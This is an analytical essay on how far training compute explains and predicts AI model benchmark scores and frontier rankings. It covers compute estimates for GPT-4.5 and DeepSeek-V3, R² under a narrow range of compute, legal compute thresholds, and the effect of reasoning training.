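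The private advantages show most clearly in small models. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on the rescaled MMLU-Pro was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached that threshold with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that using less compute lowered Minitron's score by 1.4 in log-odds, while shared progress raised it by 0.7 and the lab effect by 0.8. When models from small developers are included, the compute needed to reach the threshold fell about 8,000-fold.

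Minitron is also an example of how much compute such a comparison can leave out. 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens, which is very little. Nvidia made the model by cutting down a larger one and then training it further, and the figure evidently covers only the further training. A company that already has the larger model can produce a small one with this little compute, but a newcomer would also need the compute to train the larger one.

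### Where the 80% to 90% comes from

The headline figure concerns only the best models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B (which scored 30.2%) and GPT-4.5 (which scored 84.6%). Mertens and colleagues added up the parts of each model's score in log-odds and calculated that compute accounts for 77% of the total for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

The paper's abstract says this explains "80–90% of performance differences", but the percentages are shares of one model's score, not of the variation among frontier models.

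The percentages also depend on the amount of compute used as the baseline, and a logarithmic scale has no natural zero that would make one baseline more correct than another. The fitted coefficients reproduce both 77% and 88% with a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. A baseline of 10^21 FLOP would give 62% and 84%, and one of 10^23 FLOP would give 34% and 78%.

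Mertens and colleagues make a better comparison in an appendix, where they divide up the change from one model to the other. The starting point then cancels out. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds, and the parts are:

- compute: +2.9
- shared progress: +0.7
- lab effect (OpenAI instead of Meta): +0.3
- model effect: −1.3

If the compute figures are right, growth in compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise in the best score over two years. The model effect is strongly negative because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, date and developer would suggest, while Llama 2 70B did better.

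### GPT-4.5's compute is probably ten times too high

The contribution of 2.9 depends on GPT-4.5 having used 4.0e27 (10^27.6) FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute or size. Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of 4 or 5 trillion parameters, and *Models Table* lists 5.4 trillion. For a mixture of experts, *Models Table* counts all parameters, not just the active ones. lennxa's blog post *GPT-4.5* quotes an estimate of 5 to 7 trillion parameters in total but only about 600 billion active. Replacing 5.4 trillion with 600 billion, with all else unchanged, cuts the compute to 4.4e26 FLOP.

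Hardware estimates also suggest a lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 chips running at their peak 16-bit speed for all 165 days would perform only 1.4e27 FLOP, about a third of the figure in the study. At a more realistic utilization of 40%, the total would be between 1.2e26 and 5.6e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the model's training cost slightly below that of Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5e26 FLOP.

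The next table repeats the appendix calculation with lower figures for GPT-4.5, keeping the slope at 0.789.

| GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Contribution of compute (log-odds) | Share of the 2.5 gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0e27 | Figure in the study | 2.9 | 115% |
| 4.0e26 | A tenth of that | 2.1 | 84% |
| 2.1e26 | Ten times GPT-4, the estimate lennxa quotes | 1.9 | 75% |
| 6.4e25 | Epoch AI's list of large models | 1.5 | 59% |

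The last row deserves the least weight, because Epoch AI apparently derived that figure from benchmark scores. With a tenth of the compute, which fits the hardware estimates, compute explains by far the largest part of the gain rather than more than all of it. GPT-4.5 also looks less wasteful, because the model effect shrinks from −1.3 to about −0.5.

Keeping the slope fixed probably exaggerates the change a little. If the study overstates compute for most large closed models, correcting all of those estimates would move the models left on the chart and make the line steeper, which would restore some of compute's lost share.

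The choice of GPT-4.5 as the end point matters too. It had the highest MMLU-Pro score in the sample, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. On a coding test, a model trained with much less compute might have scored highest.

### Which checks the result passes

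Mertens and colleagues found that the shares barely changed when they bent the S-shaped curve in either direction, replaced their three periods with quarters or a smooth trend over months, or added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the major developers. They also let the compute slope differ by period and got 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. These are useful tests of the equation, but they would not detect errors in the compute figures.

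Leaving out the LifeArchitect.ai estimates gives a more direct test of the data. GPT-4.5 then drops out, and DeepSeek-V3, with 73.2%, becomes the best model of the last period. In the published table, compute contributes 1.5 in log-odds, shared progress 0.7, the lab −0.3 and the model effect −0.7. These add up to 1.2, but the table gives a total of 2.5. The total calculated from the two models' scores is 1.8. The main regression's coefficients also give a total of 1.8, with a model effect of −0.1, so the published model effect and total both look like mistakes.

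The study overstates DeepSeek-V3's compute eighteenfold. With that figure, correcting the slips leaves compute with about 80% of the gain, which seems consistent with the headline. At 3.3e24 FLOP, however, DeepSeek-V3 had only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and at the same slope compute would contribute 0.5 of the 1.8, or roughly a quarter. Most of the rest would count as shared progress or as DeepSeek's own advantage. The claim that compute dominates progress at the frontier is therefore fairly well supported if the comparison ends with GPT-4.5, but poorly supported if it ends with DeepSeek-V3.

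Repeating the analysis on MATH Level 5 with 785 models gave similar results. Compute's share of the top model's score was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last, and the factor for shared progress rose from 7.5 to 11. Adding back the ten reasoning models that Mertens and colleagues had excluded left the Shapley shares unchanged but reduced the share of frontier progress attributed to compute, although that share was still the largest.

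### What the equation predicts for two rivals

The study's numbers can also be used to compare top models from different labs in the same period, which Mertens and colleagues don't do. By their figures, GPT-4.5 had 63 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. The equation predicts scores of 90% for GPT-4.5 and 56% for DeepSeek-V3, but the actual scores were 85% and 73%. The equation ranks the two models correctly, but the gap it predicts is about three times as wide as the actual one.

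The leading American labs are much closer together in compute, so model effects matter more among them. If model effects follow a bell curve, the 41-fold spread implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 in log-odds, or 0.7 for the difference between two models. Suppose two labs have equal lab effects and one uses twice as much compute. At a slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, its expected lead is 0.24 in log-odds, which gives it a 63% chance of the higher score. At the slope of 0.47 for larger models, the chance is 58%. With ten times the compute, the chance is 87% at the first slope and 75% at the second.

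These odds are rough and probably understate how well compute predicts the top rank. They are based on a random pick from all the models each lab trained, including small and specialised ones, whereas a lab competes for first place with its best general model. Flagship models may differ less in efficiency than models in the full sample do.

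## What remains of the correlation among frontier models

Training compute can predict rank well among leading models only if the models differ more in compute than in how efficiently their developers used it. The spread in compute depends on which models count as leading, and writers use "frontier models" to mean several different groups.

### What counts as a frontier model

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it came out. An earlier version of the page used the top five. Models keep the label, so GPT-4 still counts, although many later models have used more compute.

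Another compute-based definition includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of such models will be about 14 to 16 in the years to 2028, with a 90% interval from 6 to 35. The historical count is much lower. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the median year since 2010 had three notable models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

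Laws mostly set their thresholds as a fixed number of operations. The table gives the thresholds compared in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. It also includes one from a draft bill described in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

| Law or draft | Threshold (FLOP) | Other conditions |
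|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 | Developers can rebut the presumption |
| California, SB 53 | 1e26 | Strictest rules only for developers with revenue of $500 million or more |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1e26 | California's wording since March 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1e26 | Same definition |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | 1e26 | Same definition |
| Bill drafted by Anthropic | 1e25 | Circulating in Congress in October 2026 |

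New York's law originally also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs and can gain much of its ability with little compute, but the March amendments removed that clause. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three more frontier AI bills before it in early December but had passed none.

The Center for Data Innovation argues that these numbers have no strong technical basis. The US government first used 1e26 in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to reach it, in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated past trends to project about 10 notable models above 1e26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The figure for 2027 ranges from 10 to 80 across its scenarios. Epoch AI counts separate training runs, so DeepSeek-V3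 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by further training V3, count as one model.

Epoch AI listed 33 models for the European threshold and found another 22 that it couldn't rule out. A fixed threshold covers more models over time, and most of them will eventually be far behind the leaders.

People also disagree about how far the leading models exceed these thresholds. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that 1e25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). But by McCandlish's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, including some that advanced the state of the art.

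In everyday use, "frontier" usually refers to capability. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes a frontier model as a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use. One way to apply this definition is to list the models that set a record on a capability index. Two models show how much that list can differ from one based on compute.

- OpenAI's o1-mini is the first entry in Epoch AI's series of record-setting reasoning models, with an ECI of 136.6 in September 2024. Epoch AI also thinks it probably took less than 1e25 FLOP, because it is small. It was at the frontier by capability but below even the European threshold.
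- Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6e26 FLOP, more than any earlier model in Epoch AI's data, so it qualifies under every compute-based definition. But it isn't in the series of record-setting reasoning models, which goes from o1 in December 2024 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

It is also uncertain which models count as frontier by capability, because the 90% intervals of successive record-holders can overlap. For example, o1's interval runs from 140.9 to 143.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs from 142.6 to 147.3.

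Some researchers select labs instead of models. Mertens and colleagues counted a company as a major developer if they had more than three of its models and at least one scored above 30% on the rescaled MMLU-Pro. They also included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which didn't meet both conditions, because their models were well known and performed well. Epoch AI selected companies by hardware. When it searched for models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, it reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough chips. Five Claude models made the list even though Anthropic wasn't one of the seven.

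In practice, all these definitions cover only models the public knows about. Epoch AI can't include a model its developer has never revealed, and leaderboards can't rank a model outsiders can't test. Anthropic's charts of December 2026 include three unreleased models, so the order of the labs' best internal models may differ from the published order.

### Choosing models by compute or by score

The relationship between compute and score among frontier models depends on whether a researcher selects them by compute or by score. Suppose compute and scores (in log-odds) follow bell curves across a large population of models. Suppose also that compute explains half of the variation in scores, and that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to a model's score, the slope that Mertens and colleagues found.

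R² falls from 0.50 across all models to 0.14 among the tenth with the most compute, because compute varies much less within that group while the other influences on scores vary just as much. The slope stays at 0.79, so a researcher using only these models would still estimate the effect of extra compute correctly, but with a larger margin of error.

Keeping only the tenth of models with the highest scores also reduces R² to 0.14, but the slope falls too, to 0.23. A model with modest compute gets into this group only if its developer used that compute unusually well, while a model with a lot of compute can get in with ordinary methods. Within the group, less compute therefore tends to go with better methods, which hides much of the effect of compute. Someone looking only at the top of a leaderboard could conclude that more compute hardly helps, even though every developer in this population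 gains 0.79 from a tenfold increase.

This is probably not the main reason Mertens and colleagues found a slope of only 0.47 among larger models, because they divided the models by compute. But they used scores to choose the major developers, which may have lowered the slope a little.

Selecting only the best score at each level of compute makes the relationship look tighter. Pimpale and colleagues used a similar rule to get their R² of 0.91 for Arena ratings. Zhang and colleagues found that among models with only pre-training, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less. But after post-training, the highest scores at each level of compute rose much more consistently with compute. Both findings can be true of the same developers, since the highest scores leave out models that performed poorly for their compute.

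Missing data also limit which models can be included in the correlation. Closed models often lack a compute figure, and Epoch AI's staff said in a LessWrong discussion of the ECI that their test results are less complete for small models because they prioritize frontier models. The models with both a score and a compute figure are therefore not a random sample of closed models or of small ones.

### The arithmetic of a narrow range

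The loss of correlation within a narrow band of compute can be calculated with a short formula:

R² = (β × s)² / ((β × s)² + r²)

where β is the compute slope and s the standard deviation of compute in orders of magnitude. The standard deviation is a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. The residual spread r is the standard deviation, in log-odds, of everything else that affects scores.

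In Mertens and colleagues' full sample, the 95th percentile of training compute is 1,321 times the 5th, a gap of 3.12 orders of magnitude. Those percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart on a bell curve, so s, the standard deviation of compute in orders of magnitude, is about 0.95. With a slope of 0.79, the part of the score that depends on compute has a standard deviation of 0.79 × 0.95 = 0.75. If r, the standard deviation of the rest of the score, is also 0.75, compute explains half of the variation in scores. That is close to the study's R² of 0.53, although the study's equation also used the period and the lab.

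A value of s = 0.3 roughly describes frontier models within a factor of ten of the largest run, since models spread evenly over one order of magnitude have a standard deviation of 0.29. With this value, the part of the score that depends on compute has a standard deviation of only 0.24, and R² is 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.5625), or 0.09. Leaving the smallest models out of Epoch AI's GPQA data had a similar effect.

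The value of r matters just as much, and it is probably smaller for flagship models than for 809 assorted models. The table gives R² for three values of r. The last column assumes an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude in researchers' estimates of each model's compute.

| Spread of compute (s) | Residual spread (r) | R², compute known exactly | R², compute estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
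| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Halving the residual spread triples R² among frontier models, but compute still explains less than a third of the variation. The middle value, 0.50, is the spread of model effects among the major developers in Mertens and colleagues' study.

Dividing the residual spread r by the slope makes it easier to judge, because the result is in orders of magnitude of compute. If r is 0.75, one standard deviation in efficiency is equivalent to a factor of nine in compute, and if r is 0.375, it is equivalent to a factor of three. For compute to explain half of the variation among frontier models, the standard deviation in efficiency would have to be only a factor of two, the same as the spread in compute itself. A fivefold difference in efficiency, like the one between GPT-5 and Grok 4, is ordinary if the standard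 deviation is a factor of three, and smaller than usual if it is a factor of nine. One pair isn't conclusive, but it is some reason to prefer the lower half of the table.

A flatter slope would weaken the correlation further. With the slope of 0.47 that Mertens and colleagues found among larger models, R² is 0.03 when r is 0.75 and 0.12 when r is 0.375.

Pooling frontier models from several years largely undoes the narrowing. At its usual pace, frontier compute grows 125-fold in three years. If the models at any one date have a spread of 0.3, the pooled spread is about 0.68, and R² rises to between 0.34 and 0.67 for the same two values of r. Better methods over those years would strengthen the correlation further. R² could therefore be high for frontier models from 2023 to 2026 even if it were very low for the leading models of any single month.

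### How errors in compute weaken the correlation

Random errors in the compute estimates move models left and right on the chart without changing their scores. If e is the standard deviation of the errors, R² is multiplied by

s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 0.95 and e = 0.3, this is 0.91, so the errors barely affect a study of all models. With s = 0.3 and the same e, it is 0.5, because the errors are as large as the real differences between the models.

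The value of 0.3 comes from the confidence levels in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which gives 90% intervals of a factor of 3 either way for estimates marked "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". On a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.48, so the standard deviation for a "Confident" estimate is 0.48 divided by 1.645, or 0.29.

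This is optimistic for the leading labs. Epoch AI labels a compute estimate "Confident" only if the developer reported the details or the estimate needs just a small assumption, such as the chips' utilization. It lists GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, although its detailed calculation for that model had a much narrower interval. It also advises excluding estimates derived from benchmark scores when comparing compute with benchmarks.

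Errors in compute estimates can also put the labs in the wrong order. Suppose outsiders estimate that one lab used twice as much compute as another, a difference of 0.30 orders of magnitude, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, so the estimated difference is 0.71 standard errors from zero. If the errors are normally distributed, there is a 76% chance that the first lab used more compute.

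The next table repeats the calculation for Epoch AI's three confidence levels. The R² column starts from the most favourable frontier case above, where compute would explain 29% of the variation if the compute figures were known exactly.

| Confidence level | Error (orders of magnitude) | R² | Order right, estimates 2× apart | Order right, estimates 10× apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 0.15 | 77% | 99% |
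| Likely | 0.61 | 0.06 | 64% | 88% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 0.03 | 59% | 78% |

These chances assume that nothing else is known about the labs' compute. If an analyst already had good reason to think the leading labs were close together, with a spread of 0.3, part of an estimated twofold gap would probably be error, and the 76% would fall to 69%. Errors that two estimates share do less harm than independent ones. If an analyst overestimates utilization by the same factor for both labs, both compute figures will be too high by that factor and their order won't change.

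A lab that used more compute than another is only moderately more likely to have the better model. If it is known to have used twice as much, it has a 59% chance of the higher score with a residual spread of 0.75, and a 67% chance with a spread of 0.375. If the twofold gap is an estimate with errors of 0.3, the chances fall to 58% and 65%. Better compute data would improve these predictions only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences in efficiency.

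### When one lab has ten times the compute

Compute predicts rankings much better when the gap in compute is larger. With errors of 0.3, a tenfold difference between two estimates correctly identifies which model used more compute 99% of the time. If one lab really has ten times the training compute of another, its model has a 77% chance of scoring higher when the residual spread is 0.75, and a 93% chance when it is 0.375.

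Gaps of this size exist between groups of labs. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. Capability rankings show the same division. In data running to at least December 2025, Epoch AI finds that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

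The division between open and closed models is similar. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones, with an average gap of 8 ECI points. Under the older ECI method, a top model needed a 4.4-point lead to be 95% likely to be the better one, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap nearly twice that size.

This is good evidence that labs with far less compute rarely take first place, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training compute, because the spending figures cover all of a company's compute and the richer labs have other advantages. Several of the Chinese labs also release open models, so the two comparisons include some of the same companies.

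Including labs with less compute can also raise the correlation. If a chart has two equally large groups of models, one with ten times the compute of the other, and compute within each group has a spread of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the overall spread is 0.58. Combining the groups raises R² from 0.09 to 0.27 if the residual spread is 0.75, or from 0.29 to 0.60 if it is 0.375. Most of the increase comes from the gap between the groups, so a researcher who included Chinese labs among the frontier developers could report a solid correlation that would be of little help in predicting whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's model ranks higher.

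### Published figures for the frontier alone

No published study seems to report the correlation between training compute and capability for the leading labs' models at one date. The closest is probably Mertens and colleagues' regression on the 61 larger models from major developers, which has an R² of 0.61. But those models came out over two and a half years, and the regression includes period and lab as predictors alongside compute. With twelve predictors and 61 models, chance alone would produce an R² of about 0.20, and the usual correction lowers 0.61 to 0.52. None of these figures shows how much compute alone explains differences between competing models released around the same time.

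Epoch AI has observed that a narrow range also affects how well benchmarks agree with each other. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI notes that this window is short enough for benchmarks to rank some models differently.

Even with perfect access to data, a study of one date would have very few models. If it found a correlation of 0.30 (an R² of 0.09) among 15 models, the 95% interval would run from mildly negative (−0.25) to strongly positive (0.70). A study would need about 170 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlations in the last column of the first R² table, if the residual spread is 0.75 and compute estimates have errors of 0.3. With a residual spread of 0.375, it would need about 50. Both numbers exceed the forecast of 6 to 35 models within a factor of ten of the largest run.

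## How reasoning training and thinking time changed the relation

A study can include 50 or 170 models by pooling several years of releases, but this only works if the same amount of training compute produces about the same capability in each year. That has not been true since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They scored far higher than older models with similar training compute, and their scores also depend on how much thinking time the tester allows.

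### Why a FLOP of reasoning training could be worth more

Most of the text a model sees in pre-training has little to do with solving hard problems. In reasoning training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions or programming tasks, and reinforcement learning makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. The model already has much of the knowledge it needs from pre-training, and reasoning training teaches it to use that knowledge, for example by writing out intermediate steps and checking them.

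The returns were also high because labs had used so little compute for post-training. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. In its September 2025 essay on GPT-5, Epoch AI judged that, with the new methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1, tripling post-training takes 2 extra units, while tripling pre-training takes 200.

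A simplified formula shows how this advantage shrinks as labs use it:

S = a × log P + b × log R

where S is capability, P pre-training compute, R reasoning-training compute, and a and b are constants. One extra FLOP raises S in proportion to a/P if the lab spends it on pre-training, and b/R if it spends it on reasoning training. If a and b are equal and P is 100 times R, a FLOP of reasoning training is worth 100 FLOP of pre-training. Once R has grown to a tenth of P it is worth only 10, and when the two are equal the advantage is gone. (The formula leaves out that reasoning training depends on a strong pre-trained model to work with.)

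In an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, compute for reasoning training would grow from 1% of a fixed pre-training budget to 100% in six to ten months.

The same essay compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 at its highest thinking setting. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. On Denain's trend of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, 10% more pre-training would have raised the GPQA Diamond score by half a point. Raising it by 29 points would have taken about 260 times the compute.

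The 29 points in this comparison overstate the effect of training alone, because o1-high also spends more time thinking during the test. OpenAI also hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o.

The starting point is better documented for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental Chinese reasoning model, which scored 10% on the 2024 AIME maths competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 training steps. Those steps used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. Competition maths is close to ideal for this method because a program can check every answer. Gains on a broad index are smaller.

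### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI had historically used around 100 times more compute for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Rough hardware estimates in the section on splitting score differences put GPT-4.5 between 1.2e26 and 5.6e26 FLOP. GPT-5 comes to about 1e26 FLOP, based on Ho and colleagues' ratio of a fifth of Grok 4's compute. GPT-5 still scored higher on the ECI, with 150.0 compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

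In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With reasoning training, the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls this tenfold reduction in pre-training a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies by benchmark. OpenAI seems to have used only part of the gain to save compute, since on the figures above GPT-5 used well over a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute at most points in the range and performed much better.

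According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself because that would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires running the model repeatedly on practice tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a large model, and OpenAI would have needed many experiments to get the method working at that size. It probably also lacked enough high-quality practice tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, because OpenAI could have used a large model to train a small one.

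Chips were also scarce. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP, the next hundredfold step after GPT-4, would need at least 200,000 of them. That run would probably have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while OpenAI also needed chips to run experiments and serve users.

These explanations are outsiders' inferences, but they are consistent with each other, and none of them requires larger pre-training runs to have stopped helping. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made the same point in a post that Transformer quotes, saying that labs were waiting to scale up pre-training until the returns to reasoning training came down to the usual logarithmic pattern.

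### Whether GPT-6 returned to larger runs

In September 2025 Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because reasoning training would soon be too expensive to keep scaling on its own. It acknowledged that shortages of good training data and practice tasks could prevent this.

The forecast appears to have been right. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its largest training run yet, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies them as Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. OpenAI's Aidan Clark told reporters that they were used for pre-training, according to 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026).

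OpenAI hasn't published a FLOP count or the length of the run. For scale, 100,000 chips as fast as an H100 would perform about 3e26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. Blackwell chips do roughly two and a half times as many 16-bit operations per second, which gives nearly 8e26, more than the top of the range for GPT-4.5. With 8-bit arithmetic, the total could double to 1.5e27. In that case, You's statement to Transformer in 2025 not to expect a pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027 would have been a few months too cautious.

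Astra may not have been the first of the larger runs. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, includes a guess of about 1e27 FLOP for an OpenAI model codenamed Spud. The guess assumes 300 megawatts of chips running for three months, so it estimates what OpenAI could have done with its chip supply.

The larger run produced a leading model, but one that scored close to the existing trend. Epoch AI gives Astra an ECI of 166, and the trend line through earlier record-setting reasoning models reaches 165.3 on its release date. The larger run may have been necessary to stay on that line once the easy gains from reasoning training had run out. One model is not enough evidence to establish that, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was only two points behind.

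### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after the full version of o1. It built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3e24 FLOP to train. If R1's reinforcement learning took about a fifth of that, as R1-Zero's did, R1's total training compute was about 4e24 FLOP.

The estimate of about 4e25 FLOP for o1's total training compute is only speculation. Epoch AI writes that o3, o1's successor, took less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or less than about 6e25 FLOP. Since o1 probably took less than o3, 4e25 is plausible, but so is 2e25. The table also lists ECI scores from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

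| Model | Released | Reasoning model? | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 3.3e24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | About 4e24 | 139.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 4e25, speculative | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | About 1e26 | 150.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 | 137.6 |

Reasoning training and longer thinking raised DeepSeek's score by 6.6 points with a fifth more training compute. The resulting model, R1, scored two points higher than GPT-4.5, which used at least 30 times as much training compute.

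The order by compute matches the order by score among the three reasoning models and also between the other two. But across all five, the rank correlation is only 0.4, because GPT-4.5 has the most compute and the second-lowest score. Five hand-picked models can't give a reliable correlation, but they show that pooling the two types without distinguishing them can hide the match within each type.

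### What the two trends mean for older fits

Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the models that set ECI records. The line through ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year. The line through thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, rises by 14. When GPT-4.5 came out, the reasoning line was already 8 points higher.

Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the analysis can't show how non-reasoning models would have developed after that. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of the index as a whole found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% in October 2024. The dates are close enough to make reasoning training the most likely main cause, but something else may have started the acceleration.

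Training compute explains little of the rise in the best ECI score from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025. The score rose by 21 points, while training compute less than tripled. The slope that Ho and colleagues found within Meta's model families works out at about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, so tripling compute should add just over 4 points. About four-fifths of the rise would then come from better methods, including reasoning training, and from thinking time.

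A fit made on older models therefore underestimates the scores of reasoning models. On the line through Epoch AI's twenty GPQA results, which end in October 2024, o1-high's score of 77% corresponds to about 3e28 FLOP, roughly sixty times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Adding newer models to the same line doesn't fix this, because reasoning models need at least their own intercept and probably their own slope. Giving each lab a single effect for all years would also mislead, because it would spread OpenAI's head start of a few months in reasoning training over its whole history.

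### What the total should include

Reasoning training also made it harder to say what a model's training compute is. When pre-training made up 90% to 99% of the total, no lab's ranking depended on the rest. In its estimates, Epoch AI adds pre-training and post-training compute but leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. Generating synthetic data counts toward training compute under the EU AI Act but did not under the 2023 US executive order.

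Generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though Epoch AI calls that model an extreme case. Some labs generate more than text. Moonshot, for example, used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Reinforcement learning may also need a reward model, a separate model that grades answers, and a lab may generate millions of answers to train one.

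Distilled models raise a bigger problem for measuring training compute, because their own training runs may be small while their teachers' runs were large. Counting the teacher's compute in full makes sense for estimating what a newcomer would need, as with Nvidia's Minitron. But it counts the same operations more than once when one teacher trains several models, as when Meta used Llama 4 Behemoth to teach two smaller models.

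Two invented models show how much the choice of which compute to count can matter. Model X used 1e26 FLOP for pre-training, 1e25 for reinforcement learning and 2.5e25 to generate synthetic data. Model Y used 6e25 for pre-training and 6e25 for reinforcement learning, and learned partly from a teacher model that had used 3e26.

| What the total includes | Model X (FLOP) | Model Y (FLOP) | Larger total |
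|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 1.00e26 | 0.60e26 | X |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 1.10e26 | 1.20e26 | Y |
| Plus synthetic data | 1.35e26 | 1.20e26 | X |
| Plus the teacher's training | 1.35e26 | 4.20e26 | Y |

If Model X scores higher, compute predicts the winner under two of the four definitions. A researcher who takes one lab's figure from a paper that counts only pre-training and another lab's from a fuller total could conclude either that compute predicts the winner or that it doesn't, without noticing that the two figures measure different things.

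Failed runs and experiments are even harder to assign to a single model, because one experiment may inform several later models. They also use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on projections reported by The Information. By comparison, training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. In that case, the best-known example of a model outranking one with more compute would no longer be an exception.

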